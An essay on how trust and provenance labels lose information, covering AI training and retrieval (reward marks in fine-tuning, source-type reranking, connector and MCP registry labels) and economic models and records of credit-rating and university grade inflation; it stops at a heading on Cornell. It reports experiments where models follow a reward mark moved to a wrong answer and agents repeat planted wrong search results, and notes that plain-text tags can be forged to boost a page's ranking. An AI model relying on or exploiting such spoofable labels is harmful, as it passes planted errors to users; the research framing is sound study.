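# Keeping trust and provenance labels informative in AI training and retrieval

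## What a trust label is and how to measure what it tells you

A trust label is a mark indicating that a source, document, product or tool meets some standard. Examples include "certified organic" on a milk carton, a bond's AAA rating, a university degree and the word "verified" beside an account name. People rely on such marks when checking for themselves is impractical, as when a shopper cannot inspect the farm. Developers of AI systems rely on them for the same reason, and so do the systems themselves when they choose which web pages to base answers on or which outside software to run.

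A label saves the work of checking each item only while items that meet its standard carry it more often than items that don't. This can stop being true even if the label's wording stays the same. The issuer may grant the label too freely, earn its money from approvals, or face applicants who have learned to pass the check without meeting the standard.

### Issuers, holders and relying parties

*Verifiable Credentials Overview* (2025), from the web standards body W3C, uses a university degree to explain the roles involved in a credential. The university is the issuer, which creates the credential. The graduate is the holder, who keeps it and shows it to others. W3C calls an employer who reads it a "verifier", but "relying party", a term from web security, fits better because the employer checks that the diploma is genuine and then hires someone based on it.

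Some relying parties have much more power over issuers than others. The CA/Browser Forum, where companies that issue website certificates meet browser makers, publishes rules for issuing those certificates. According to the Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, the rules don't bind issuers until the makers of software that relies on certificates, such as browsers, adopt and enforce them. A browser maker can cut an issuer off from millions of users by refusing its certificates, while a single shopper who distrusts an organic seal has no comparable power.

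In AI, the relying party may be a model, and the label may be just a tag, which is a string of text attached to a document or message.

### Trust labels and provenance labels

A provenance label records where something came from or how it was made, not whether it is true or good. For example, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a partnership that includes Adobe and Microsoft, maintains a standard for labelling media. A camera that follows the standard records facts about a picture's origin, computes a hash (a short code that changes if anyone alters the image data), and signs the record with a secret key. When software later opens the picture, it recomputes the hash and checks the signature. If both match, nobody has altered the file since the camera signed it.

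If the photographer had hired actors to stage a riot, every check would still pass. C2PA's explainer states that a file's recorded history does not by itself establish that what the file shows is true. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024) uses "verifiable" in a similarly narrow sense. A relying party can verify that a credential is authentic and current, but that does not make the claims inside it true.

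In practice, trust labels and provenance labels depend on each other. C2PA software treats a signature as trusted only if the signer is associated with a known trust list. Someone has to judge the signers, so a place on the list is itself a trust label. A provenance label can also help a reader decide what to believe. If it shows that an article came from a particular newspaper, a reader who knows that newspaper's record can infer a reason to believe the article, but the label doesn't supply that judgment.

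### Where AI systems use labels

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a fragment of text) across an enormous collection of documents. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) introduced a method that puts each document's web address before its text, which helps the model distinguish, say, a biography from a meme about the same person. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) tested other labels on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. With either the web address or a fine-grained quality score in front of each document, the model needed only 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion.

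The address is a provenance label, and the quality score is a trust label issued by software. A language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, graded 410,000 web samples from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a simple statistical model fitted to those grades then scored the rest. Because the score measures educational value rather than accuracy, a clearly written page full of errors could score high.

Developers often lack even a record of their data's provenance. In *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) found partial tools for tracing training data but no complete system. They noted that people who merge hundreds of datasets into one collection often neglect or lose the record of where each came from.

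**Fine-tuning data.** Fine-tuning is a later, smaller round of training on chosen examples, which may carry quality grades or scores from a program that rates answers. Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, fine-tuned three open models on multiple-choice questions in which "(Reward: 5)" always appeared beside the correct option and "(Reward: 0)" beside the others. When they then moved the high mark to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97 to 100% of the time, compared with 12 to 16% for models fine-tuned on the same questions without marks. With the marks removed, average accuracy was still 72 to 78%, so an ordinary test would have missed the dependence. Replacing "Reward" with the nonsense word "Florp" made almost no difference. A model trained on a trust label while it was accurate could likewise keep relying on it after the standard for giving the label has dropped.

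**Retrieved documents.** Many AI systems answer questions by fetching outside documents, usually ranked by similarity to the question, and giving them to the model. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) multiplies similarity by a weight for the type of source, from 0.95 for peer-reviewed work down to 0.30 for AI-generated text. An AI-generated page that matches the question perfectly therefore scores 0.30, slightly below a peer-reviewed paper with a similarity of 0.32. In a small test with 120 health documents and ten questions, the share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 0.48 to 0.72. The share of planted misinformation fell only from 0.32 to 0.28, even though all of it was correctly labelled with a low-trust source type. Relabelling a planted page as peer-reviewed would more than double its score.

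People who read search results also see labels. Google's *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content* announced that a "Highly Cited" badge, which marks stories that many others have cited, would appear on more article links.

An AI agent acts by calling outside software, and somebody has to decide which software it may call. Anthropic's *Connector verification* defines three labels for connectors, the programs that link its model Claude to other services. "Verified" means Anthropic has reviewed the connector for quality and security. "Community" means the connector has passed only automated checks. "Custom" means the user added it and Anthropic has not reviewed it. Anthropic warns that a connector's developer can change its tools at any time, so even a "Verified" label is evidence only about the version Anthropic reviewed.

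The MCP Registry is a public catalogue of servers that offer tools to AI models through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. A listing in this official registry is a provenance label, because publishers must prove that they control the GitHub account or web domain in the server's name. It is not a trust label, because it doesn't show that the server is safe. The registry leaves security scanning to others. Its *moderation policy* tells users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation" and says the registry will not remove servers with security vulnerabilities.

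Such mistakes matter because agents do not reliably recognize a bad tool from its output. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with web search results rewritten to contain plausible wrong answers. On average, the models repeated the wrong answer in 68% of cases, and in 56% of cases on questions they had answered correctly without searching. Marking the results as low in reliability reduced the error in every model tested but did not eliminate it.

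### The likelihood ratio

A relying party interpreting a trust label has the same problem as a doctor interpreting a positive test, and can use the same measure, the likelihood ratio. *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* describes it as "how many times more (or less) likely" a result is in people with a disease than in people without it. For a trust label, the ratio is the share of reliable sources that carry the label divided by the share of unreliable sources that carry it.

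Suppose there are 1,000 sources, of which 800 are reliable. All of them apply for a label from an issuer that passes 90% of the reliable ones and 10% of the unreliable ones. The ratio of these two pass rates is 9. The issuer labels 720 reliable sources and 20 unreliable ones, so 97% of labelled sources are reliable.

The same answer comes from a rule that works for any mix of sources:

odds after seeing the label = odds before × likelihood ratio

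Before anyone looks at labels, the odds that a source is reliable are 800 to 200, or 4 to 1. A label with a likelihood ratio of 9 raises those odds to 36 to 1, a probability of about 97%. A label with a ratio of 1 carries no information because it leaves the odds unchanged, and one with a ratio below 1 lowers the odds that the source is reliable.

A missing label is also evidence. The careful issuer rejects 80 reliable sources and 180 unreliable ones, so a source without the label has a 31% chance of being reliable. This assumes that every source applied. Where labels are optional and few honest publishers have adopted them, a missing label is much weaker evidence, which is presumably why C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether to distrust media without its credentials.

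*Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing* lists as a strength of likelihood ratios that they do not depend on how common the disease is. The ratio can therefore measure the quality of a trust label separately from the proportion of applicants who deserve it. But *Advancing diagnostic certainty in Alzheimer’s disease* cautions that measured ratios vary with the setting and the patients. An issuer's ratio could likewise drop if new applicants are better at imitating those who deserve the label.

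### Four ways for a label to fail

The 1,000 sources can go wrong in several ways, with quite different arithmetic.

| Case | Reliable sources with label | Unreliable sources with label | Likelihood ratio | Reliable share of labelled sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful issuer | 720 of 800 | 20 of 200 | 9 | 97% |
| Falling standards: issuer passes 99% and 80% | 792 of 800 | 160 of 200 | 1.24 | 83% |
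| Flood: 4,000 more unreliable sources apply | 720 of 800 | 420 of 4,200 | 9 | 63% |
| Adverse selection: half the reliable sources stay away | 360 of 800 | 20 of 200 | 4.5 | 95% |
| Counterfeiting: half the rejected unreliable sources copy the label | 720 of 800 | 110 of 200 | 1.64 | 87% |

Label inflation happens when an issuer lowers its standards. An issuer that collects a fee for each approval has a reason to do this, and applicants add to the pressure when they can ask several issuers and show only the most favorable rating, a practice called rating shopping. In the table, 83% of the labeled sources are reliable, only three percentage points more than the 80% of all sources that were reliable to begin with.

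When bad applications flood in, a smaller share of labelled sources is reliable, even if the issuer is as careful as before. The label raises the chance that a source is reliable from 16% to 63%, a bigger increase than before the flood, but more than a third of labelled sources are still unreliable. To make 97% of labelled sources reliable again, the issuer would have to cut the share of unreliable sources it passes from 10% to about 0.5%. Changing how the issuer is paid would not help unless the money bought a much better test, but anything that made bad applications rarer would help at once. The MCP Registry already lists mass-created servers as a kind of spam that it removes.

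Adverse selection occurs when less deserving sources want the label more, perhaps because a source with an established name gains little from it. The ratio then halves, even though the issuer treats every applicant as before. If only one in ten reliable sources applied, 9% of reliable sources would carry the label, compared with 10% of unreliable ones, so the label would be slight evidence that a source is unreliable. TRUSTe, a privacy seal for websites, is the best-known case in which researchers suspected adverse selection.

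Counterfeiting bypasses the issuer, so nothing looks wrong in the issuer's records. Digital signatures prevent only this failure. They stop a stranger from forging the university's diploma, but the university can still hand out too many. A plain-text tag has no such protection, because anyone who can write the document can type the tag.

If a relying party notices only that labelled sources have got worse, it cannot tell which of these has happened. To find out, someone has to sample sources with and without the label and independently check which deserve it.

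### What different kinds of evidence can show

That independent check is the hard part, and the evidence on trust labels manages it unevenly.

Economic models assume a mix of good and bad applicants and derive what a profit-seeking issuer would do. A sound derivation shows that a way of paying issuers is enough to inflate labels under those assumptions, but not that it has done so anywhere. University grades and credit ratings have records long enough to reveal slow drift. Researchers can compare old credit ratings with whether borrowers eventually repaid or defaulted. Grades have no outcome as clear as a default, and a rise in top marks might partly reflect better students.

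Studies of web seals can compare sites with and without a seal, which comes close to measuring the ratio directly. But the sites chose whether to apply, so the comparison cannot separate the seal's effect from existing differences between sites that wanted one and sites that didn't. Field experiments can establish cause because researchers randomly assign who picks and pays the inspector, then have a second inspector repeat some of the visits. Each experiment covers one trade in one place, and applying its results to labels on documents or software relies on analogy.

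In experiments with language models, the experimenter sets both the label and the truth, but the conditions are artificial. Jia and Wu's reward marks were synthetic, their models were small by current standards, and nobody in the experiment was trying to obtain a mark dishonestly. Audits of labels now in use cover real media, datasets and tool registries, but they give a count at one date and seldom an explanation. The proposal to reserve a special tag for true statements made to a model is untested, and so far only argument supports it.

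## Economic models of why labels inflate

Economists who model labels specify what the holder, the issuer and the relying party each want and know, then work out which labels the issuer would sell and how informative those labels would be. Most of the models concern credit rating agencies such as Moody's, which charge a bond's seller for grading how likely the bond is to default. The reasoning also applies to other issuers funded by fees from those they judge, provided the models' assumptions hold for them.

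### A label that nearly everyone buys

A certifier without competitors can earn a great deal from a label that conveys almost no information. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, studied a certifier that learns what sellers know about their products and chooses how much to tell buyers. In a class of markets, a monopolist does best by revealing only whether quality is above a minimal standard.

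Suppose products are worth anything from $0 to $100, spread evenly, and buyers pay the average value of whatever they cannot tell apart. The certifier passes everything except the very worst products and charges just under $50 for a label. Buyers assume that an unlabelled product is one of the worst and offer almost nothing for it. Sellers of $10 and $90 products therefore both buy the label, which lets them charge $50, and nearly all of that goes to the certifier. Labelled products are worth $50 on average, the same as all products, so the label's likelihood ratio is close to 1.

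Buyers in this example know how little the label means, so nobody is fooled. The standard is low from the start and stays there, so the model explains why a label is uninformative, but not why a label becomes less informative over time.

The result also depends on assuming that quality is fixed. In Albano and Lizzeri's *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (2001), the seller chooses how good a product to make. The certifier then gives buyers better information, which gives the seller a reason to raise quality, though it stays below the level it would reach if buyers were fully informed.

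### Pass marks from an honest certifier

A certifier that publishes only a pass mark may be trying to inform the public rather than exploit anyone. In *Coarse Grades*, Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2014) assumed a certifier that measures quality perfectly and wants only to inform the public. They proved that if applying is voluntary and costs something, publishing exact scores is never the best policy, because it deters middling applicants.

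In this example, quality is again spread evenly from 0 to 100, and applying costs a seller the equivalent of 40 points. Under exact scoring, a seller at 80 who applies ends up with 80 − 40 = 40. Buyers assume that a seller with no score has the average quality of everyone below 80, which is also 40, so only sellers above 80 apply. If a pass mark at 50 replaces the scores, buyers estimate sellers who pass at 75 and the rest at 25. Passing is then worth 50 points, so everyone above the mark applies. The typical (root-mean-square) error in the public's estimates is 29 points with no label, 21 with exact scores and 14 with the pass mark. It falls to 10 under a mixed scheme that Harbaugh and Rasmusen call "honors", which gives a plain pass to sellers between 40 and 80 and exact scores to those above 80.

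Exact scores beat a pass mark when applying costs little. In this example, the two are equally good at a cost of about 31 points. Harbaugh and Rasmusen showed that for any cost and any spread of quality, either a pass mark or an honors scheme is at least as good as every alternative.

Their count of environmental labels fits the theory. Of 174 voluntary labels, only five gave exact grades or more than a few levels, while all five mandatory labels did. They caution that this difference may arise simply because governments find it easier to mandate labels where quality is easy to measure.

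The pass marks in these two models look identical on the product, but almost every seller carries the one that Lizzeri's monopolist sells, while half the sellers in the honest certifier's example have no label. Before relying on any pass mark, it is worth finding out what share of sellers lack it.

### Asking several raters and showing the best verdict

Honest raters can still produce inflated labels if the seller decides which ratings the public sees. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) describes such a model by Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in which raters truthfully report noisy findings. Noisier findings give sellers more room to shop for a good rating at the expense of naive investors.

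If the raters' errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s, two raters' scores differ by 1.13s on average, and the higher score lies half that distance above their midpoint. A seller who shows only the higher score therefore gains 0.56s on average. The table also shows what happens to the careful issuer from the earlier example when each source may try several equally careful issuers and needs only one pass.

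| Raters asked | Average inflation of the best score | Reliable sources with a pass | Unreliable sources with a pass | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 90% | 10% | 9 |
| 2 | 0.56s | 99% | 19% | 5.2 |
| 3 | 0.85s | 99.9% | 27% | 3.7 |
| 5 | 1.16s | over 99.9% | 41% | 2.4 |

If a rater's errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of five honest scores is about 12 points too high on average. Raters who share a method tend to make the same mistakes, so choosing the highest of their scores inflates the label less. Labels on things that are hard to judge should inflate most, because raters' errors vary more on them.

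A reader who knew that every seller had asked two raters could correct each score by subtracting 0.56s. The corrected score would be slightly more accurate than a single rating, because the better of two scores has a standard deviation of only 0.83s. Scores mislead readers who don't know how many raters each seller asked, because a seller who tried five looks more than a standard deviation better than an equally good seller who tried one.

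Sellers can also adjust the product instead of changing the rater. In one version of their model, Bolton and colleagues assume that the rater measures perfectly and tells the truth, and that all investors take ratings at face value. A seller that gets a bad rating can split the bond into a safer part, which it sells, and a riskier part, which it keeps. The seller makes the safer part just good enough for a good rating, and investors bear the entire loss by overpaying.

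### When approving a bad item pays

The rater may also lie. An issuer that earns a fee f for each approval, and loses V if someone catches it approving a bad item, gains from approving one when

f > pV

where p is the chance of being caught. Bolton and colleagues derive a rule of this form. In their model investors punish a rater only after a default, when they can tell whether it lied. The chance of being caught is therefore the chance that a bond the rater privately thinks bad really is bad, multiplied by the chance that a bad bond defaults. In a boom fewer bonds default, so p falls. Bolton and colleagues also expect more investors to take ratings on trust in good times, which raises what a rater can charge for a good rating. Both changes encourage inflation. A more accurate rater is easier to catch, but its approval is also worth more, so better measurement alone may not keep it honest.

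If an issuer earns a fee of 100 for approving a bad item and loses V = 50,000 if caught, the probability of being caught, p, must exceed 0.2% to deter it. The table shows the issuer's expected loss, pV, from one bad approval when an inspector checks 20 labels at random each year and always recognizes a bad item.

| Labels issued | Chance that a given label is checked | Expected loss if V stays at 50,000 | Expected loss if V is 50 per label issued |
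|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.02% | 10 | 1,000 |

If V, the amount an issuer has to lose, is fixed, twenty checks are more than enough to deter the small issuer but too few to deter the large one, which would need more than 200. If V grows in proportion to the number of labels, twenty checks deter both. The number of checks needed therefore depends on whether an issuer that grows a hundredfold has a hundred times as much to lose.

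For an issuer whose only punishment is lost business, V should grow with the fee. In a two-period version of their model, Bolton and colleagues set V equal to the fees the rater would have earned later. The condition for lying, f > pV, becomes f > p × δ × f, where δ is the weight of the future relative to the present. The fee cancels out, and the rater lies when pδ is less than 1. Paying such a rater more would not make it more honest, because a higher fee raises the temptation and the punishment equally. Its honesty depends instead on how much future business it expects. Bolton and colleagues suggest that δ is large when a boom begins and small when it is about to end.

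Other work gives reasons why V might not keep pace. In *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, Bar-Isaac and Shapiro let the value of a reputation vary with fee income, default rates, competition for analysts and expectations about the future, so V can fall even if the number of ratings stays the same. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, found that the fear of losing a reputation keeps a rater honest only if enough of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. Once complex products are a major source of income, there is always some probability that the rater is too lax, and it inflates with certainty when its reputation is good enough. Bolton and colleagues describe the resulting cycle, in which a rater builds a reputation through accurate ratings and then uses it to sell inflated ones. A long clean record is therefore less reassuring than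 it looks, particularly if a label issuer has recently moved into a lucrative and hard-to-judge line of work.

The temptation to inflate may also grow. Bolton and colleagues find that a rater is more inclined to inflate for a seller that brings large or repeated business. A customer with 1,000 products at 100 each pays 100,000 in fees, twice the V in the example, and refusing one product may put all of it at risk.

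The simple rule also covers only the first bad approval. If a fifth of an issuer's 100,000 labels are undeserved, twenty random checks will expose it with a probability of about 99%. But it has collected 2 million in fees for those labels and stands to lose only 50,000. Extra checks can't help, because the issuer is already almost certain to be caught. A penalty of 50 per label issued would cost it 5 million and make the fraud unprofitable.

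Treating V as fixed is therefore reasonable for a flat fine or a deposit, but not for losing the right to issue labels. When a browser maker stops accepting an issuer's website certificates, the issuer loses its future fees from them, however large those fees have become.

### When rules require the label

Regulators sometimes give a label a value unrelated to the information it carries about quality, for instance by letting a pension fund buy only highly rated bonds. In the model that Opp, Opp and Harris (2013) present in *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation*, rules that favour top-rated bonds always increase their number. These rules can make ratings more or less informative, but if the advantage they give top-rated bonds is large enough, the rater stops gathering information and inflates its ratings to help investors get around the rules.

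As a simplified example, suppose half of all bonds are good, an accurate top rating adds 3 to a good bond's price, and regulation adds b to the price of any top-rated bond. A careful rater can charge 3 + b but sells ratings only to the good half, so it earns (3 + b)/2 per bond on the market. A rater that approves every bond can charge only b, but it sells to everyone and so earns b per bond. Approving everything pays better once b exceeds 3. This can happen without any investor being deceived, because investors pay b for permission to hold the bond. They would probably keep paying it after a scandal, which lowers V.

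In *Rating Agencies*, Cole and Cooley also blame regulators' reliance on ratings more than the fact that sellers pay for them. In their model, the rater's concern for its reputation is enough to keep ratings sound, except for a distortion that arises because sellers can hide ratings they have bought. This result is more hopeful than that of Mathis and colleagues, and the two models differ on whether reputation is enough without regulatory pressure.

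None of this is an argument against compulsory labels in general. The US EnergyGuide label, which Harbaugh and Rasmusen cite as a mandatory one, shows a large appliance's energy use whether it is high or low. Requiring such a label prevents sellers of poor products from withholding that information. In Opp and colleagues' model, ratings inflate because a rule that accepts only top-rated bonds creates demand for that particular rating.

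### Schools that give easy grades

Schools want their graduates to get good jobs, so they have a reason to inflate grades even though they do not sell them. Chan, Li and Suen (2007), in *A Signaling Theory of Grade Inflation*, assume that employers who see many good grades cannot tell whether a school has many good students or grades leniently. In equilibrium the school inflates grades, even though it would be better off if it could commit to grading honestly.

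In a simple model, a school has 100 students, of whom 60 are good in a strong year and 30 in a weak one. The two kinds of year are equally common, and employers see only the number of As. If the school gives 60 As every year, employers learn that an A student is good 75% of the time. In a weak year the school gains, because employers treat 60 students as probably good instead of 30 as certainly good. In a strong year its good students lose, because employers discount their As. Averaged over both years, the As carry as much credit as honest grades would, the equivalent of 45 good students. But in weak years 30 students end up in jobs that don't suit them, which is a net loss. Honest grading would avoid this loss, but in any given weak year the school does better by inflating, and employers know it.

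Inflation can also spread. In a 2005 draft, Chan and colleagues described easy grades as "strategic complements", meaning that when one school grades more easily, others gain more from doing so. A school that suddenly awarded twice as many As would look suspicious if it were the only one, but less so if its neighbours did the same.

Yang and Yip (2003), in *An Economic Theory of Grade Inflation*, reach a similar result by treating the good grade as something universities share. Suppose 100 universities each award 1,000 deserved As, and employers don't distinguish between them. If one university adds 200 undeserved As, the share of As that are deserved falls only from 100% to 99.8%, and the other 99 universities bear almost all of the harm. If every university does it, the share falls to 83%. This account fits any label that many issuers grant under one name. In Chan and colleagues' model,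 by contrast, a single school that employers can identify inflates its grades even though it bears the harm itself.

Not everyone agrees that inflation leaves employers worse off. According to a VoxEU column on a model by Boleslavsky and Cotton, schools that are free to grade strategically will distort their grades, but they also have more reason to improve their teaching, and their students have more reason to work. Employers may then gain more from better graduates than they lose from vaguer transcripts. As in Albano and Lizzeri's model, the conclusion changes once quality can respond to the label.

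### Whether more issuers would help

When the US Congress passed a law on rating agencies, it found that two firms served most of the market and that "additional competition is in the public interest" (quoted in Bizzotto). Lizzeri's model offers some support for this view, since competition among certifiers can lead them to reveal everything they know. A monopoly certifier profits by lumping good sellers in with bad ones, but a rival could presumably attract the good sellers by offering to tell buyers how good they are.

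Bolton and colleagues find instead that a market with one honest rater works better than a market with two. When a single rater finds a bond bad, the seller can only decline to publish the rating, and sophisticated investors correctly infer that it was bad. With two raters, the seller can publish a good rating and hide a bad one. Trusting investors then overpay, the high price drives sophisticated investors out of the market, and the second rater's information goes unused.

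Bolton and colleagues allow one exception, in which two honest raters do better than a single rater that lies. It arises only when few investors are trusting and a second rating adds little information. The exception disappears in their two-period version, because one rater and two raters become honest under the same condition. But two periods give weak support for a general claim about reputation, since the raters always lie in the second period, when they no longer have a reason to protect their reputations. Bolton and colleagues themselves say that a model with an unlimited horizon would be of interest.

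Camanho, Deb and Liu (2010), in *Credit Rating and Competition*, also find that competition lowers expected welfare, but in their model this is because raters inflate more when they compete. Bolton and colleagues mainly blame sellers, who can hide verdicts they dislike. Publishing every verdict would prevent such shopping but would not stop a rater from lying to win customers.

Much of the disagreement with Lizzeri comes from two assumptions. Lizzeri's certifiers commit in advance to a rule about what they will disclose, and buyers understand that rule. Bolton and colleagues' raters don't commit to a rule, and some of their investors believe whatever rating they see. The case against competition therefore applies to raters competing for sellers who can see ratings privately and choose which to publish. Bolton and colleagues show that if every seller had to buy a rating from both raters, the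 raters would have no reason to lie and the market would do as well as their accuracy allowed. Similarly, the average of two honest scores has no upward bias and a standard deviation of 0.71s, so a second rater is useful as long as readers see both scores.

Paying raters in advance, whatever they conclude, removes their reason to inflate ratings, but sellers can still hide bad ones. Bolton and colleagues would therefore also require every rating to be published. A rater paid in advance could still save money by doing careless work, so they add oversight of its methods. Researchers later tested a related combination of fixed pay and back-checks on pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. Mathis and colleagues propose a "platform-pays" system, in which a trading platform takes over hiring and paying raters.

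The models also differ in how many naive relying parties they need. In Bolton and colleagues' model, the result on competition requires many. A seller without a rating can sell one unit to every investor, while a seller with a good rating can sell two units to each trusting investor, but at a lower price per unit. Catering to trusting investors alone therefore pays only if they make up more than half of the market. Lizzeri's model and Chan and colleagues' model need no naive parties. The employers in Chan and colleagues' model discount grades correctly on average but cannot tell which ones to discount.

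Telling relying parties how many raters a seller consulted would therefore help against shopping, but not against a label that everyone knows is weak and buys because a rule requires it. It might also fail with some "trusting" investors. Bolton and colleagues' examples include pension fund managers whose pay barely depends on returns, and who therefore have little reason to look behind a rating even after a warning. The language models that Jia and Wu fine-tuned were "trusting" because they had been trained to follow the mark. A seller could exploit an automated relying party of this kind even if its developers understood the label well, so it would need retraining or an outside check on its sources.

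## University grades and attempts to hold them down

An A on a transcript is a trust label issued by the teacher. American universities have awarded a growing share of As for decades, and several have tried to stop this with rules that other issuers of trust labels could copy.

### The record

*Grading in American Colleges and Universities* (Rojstaczer and Healy, 2010) reports that average grades at American colleges have risen by about 0.1 points a decade since the 1960s, on a scale where an A counts as 4 and a B as 3. A later paper by Rojstaczer and Healy, covered by the radio station KUNC in *Study* (2011), found that As made up 43% of all letter grades, 28 percentage points more than in 1960. Hot Air's *The rise of the "gentleman’s A" and the GPA arms race* (2016) quotes a further update that put the share at 15% in 1940 and 45% in 2013. Nearly all of the rise therefore came after 1960.

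Conversable Economist's *Grade Inflation* (2014) quotes the two researchers' caution that their grade averages cover 11 to 13 schools in the early 1960s and more than 80 in the early 2000s, so some of the early change may reflect which schools are in the data.

Harvard's own records show a steeper rise. Claybaugh (2025), writing as the college's dean of undergraduate education, reported in *Re-Centering Academics at Harvard College* that As made up 24% of grades in 2005, 40.3% in 2015 and 60.2% in 2025. Harvard's guidelines define an A as work of "exceptional quality". The table shows how much an employer could learn from an A if a fifth of students' work were exceptional and all of it got an A.

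| Year | Share of grades that are As | Share of other work that gets an A | Likelihood ratio | Share of As that are exceptional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 24% | 5% | 20 | 83% |
| 2015 | 40.3% | 25% | 3.9 | 50% |
| 2025 | 60.2% | 50% | 2.0 | 33% |

Claybaugh reports that prize committees now use confidential letters to learn which of Harvard's many students with As stood out.

About half of the teachers she surveyed said they could not give students the grades they had earned. Teachers compete for enrolments, which bring their departments jobs and funding for graduate students, and one teacher called the result a "race to the bottom". They also fear bad student ratings, although grades only weakly predict those ratings in Harvard's data.

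### Better students or lower standards

If students' work has improved, more of them deserve As, and the grading standard may not have changed. *A’s Are Rising at Princeton, With No Changes in Sight* (Cipriano, 2026) quotes an economics professor who says grades at Princeton accurately reflect exam results and better theses, because students have more resources than a decade ago. *Quest for Knowledge and Pursuit of Grades* (Bar and Zussman, 2005) estimates that students' higher admission test scores explained about a third of the rise in grades at Cornell between 2000 and 2004.

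The most direct test of whether grading standards fell comes from two required science courses at a public liberal arts college that gave identical final exams in different years (Denning, Eide and colleagues, 2021, *Why Have College Completion Rates Increased?*). Later students got higher course grades than earlier students with the same exam score. Better preparation or teaching should have raised exam scores too, so this points to lower standards. But these are two courses at one college, and students might have improved at coursework that the exam didn't cover.

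Denning and colleagues found that grades at nine large public universities rose even among students with the same test scores, majors and first-semester courses. Nationally, 17-year-olds' scores in maths and reading had barely changed since the 1970s, while a growing share of them went to college.

Inside Higher Ed describes a national study that found "virtually no support" for grade inflation and no significant weakening of the link between grades and later pay. But its data run from 1972 to 1992 and do not include the period in which Harvard's As more than doubled.

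A university that keeps old papers could find out why grades rose in its own courses by shuffling essays from 2005 and 2025, removing the dates and asking today's teachers to mark them all. If essays that earned a B in 2005 now earned an A, the standard would have fallen, but if they still earned a B, the students would have improved.

Even if grades rose because students really improved, an A that 60% of students deserve couldn't show which of them are best, though it would still be good evidence that each had met the standard. Whether that is a failure depends on what the person using the grade wants to know. An employer hiring a bookkeeper may only need to know that an applicant is competent, while a prize committee needs to know how the candidates rank.

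### Wellesley's ceiling on average grades

Wellesley College, a small women's college near Boston, adopted a rule in fall 2004 that average grades in introductory and intermediate courses with at least ten students should not exceed 3.33, a B-plus. A teacher with an unusually good class could write to the administration to explain a higher average.

*The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College* (Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana, 2014) uses transcripts from 1998 to 2008 to compare changes in departments that had to cut their grades with changes in economics and most of the sciences, which already graded below the ceiling. This controls for anything that affected the whole college equally, but not for a trend that happened to favour economics at the same time.

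Grades in the capped departments fell by about 0.17 points relative to those in other departments. Their share of straight As, which was 29% before the rule, dropped by 14 percentage points. Teachers gave more Bs instead, and very low grades hardly increased. From spring 2006, averages rose slightly above the ceiling again.

The capped departments lost students as a result. Relative to the other departments, their enrolments in the affected courses fell by about 18.6% and their number of majors by about 30%. These figures probably overstate the capped departments' own losses, because a student who switches from sociology to economics lowers one group's count and raises the other's. Enrolments in advanced courses, which the rule didn't cover, showed no such change, so a general drift away from those subjects is a less likely explanation.

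After a rule changed grades at Wellesley, student ratings of teachers fell by 0.11 on a four-point scale, and the share of "do not recommend" ratings rose from 5% to about 7%. This supports teachers' fear of strict grading better than Harvard's weak correlation does, because the change in grades came from a rule.

Grades fell most for students who had entered with low test scores and for Black students, whose grades dropped by about 0.36 points. Butcher and colleagues suggest that compressed grades had been hiding existing gaps, and that seeing those gaps could help the college direct academic support. They also say that pressure over grades may have hurt some students, so the rule may have caused part of the wider gap.

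The committee that elects students to the honour society Phi Beta Kappa seems not to have needed the reform. It chose no fewer students from the capped departments, relative to the others, than it had before the cap. Butcher and colleagues infer that it was already adjusting for which departments graded generously. An employer who sees one Wellesley transcript a year can't make that adjustment.

### Princeton's target

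In 2004 Princeton began asking each department to limit A-range grades (A-plus, A and A-minus) to 35% of its course grades. Departments never quite met that target. The share was 39.3% in 2005, according to the Office of the Dean of the College's *Undergraduate Grading Report for AY 2024-2025*, and 41.8% in 2010–13, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly.

Princeton's faculty dropped the target in October 2014 and left standards to the departments. Princeton University's *Princeton faculty approves changes to grading policy* (2014) gives the reviewing committee's reasons: people "too often misinterpreted" the targets as quotas, and students felt they were competing for a limited supply of As. Quartz's *Princeton is giving up ground in its fight against grade inflation* adds that the policy put off some applicants.

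Measured harm to graduates played little part. Princeton University (2006) had reported "no discernible ill effects" on their prospects, and Cipriano reports that the 2014 committee also found no damage to job searches or graduate school applications.

By 2024–25, Princeton's A-range share had reached 66.7%. Princeton has no comparison group like Wellesley's, but Harvard is a rough one. Harvard's share of straight As rose by 16 percentage points from 2005 to 2015, while Princeton's A-range share rose by less than three points between 2005 and 2010–13. After Princeton dropped the target, its share rose by about 25 points. The two universities' measures differ, and better students could explain some of the later rise, but the timing suggests that the target held grades down even though Princeton missed it. Clarence Rowley, who chaired the 2014 committee, told Cipriano that it may have been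 "overly optimistic" to leave the matter to departments.

Because so many students get As, some Princeton teachers now use the A-plus to mark the top few percent of a class, although the rules reserve it for "extraordinary merit". In 2025, eleven departments gave an A-plus to at least a tenth of their senior theses. Adding a label above an inflated one restores some information, but nothing here stops the new label from inflating too.

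Wellesley limited average grades and Princeton set targets for whole departments, so neither policy is a direct test of a cap on As in each course. Claybaugh nevertheless describes both as caps of that kind, and notes that both faculties later lifted them.

### Cornell's published medians

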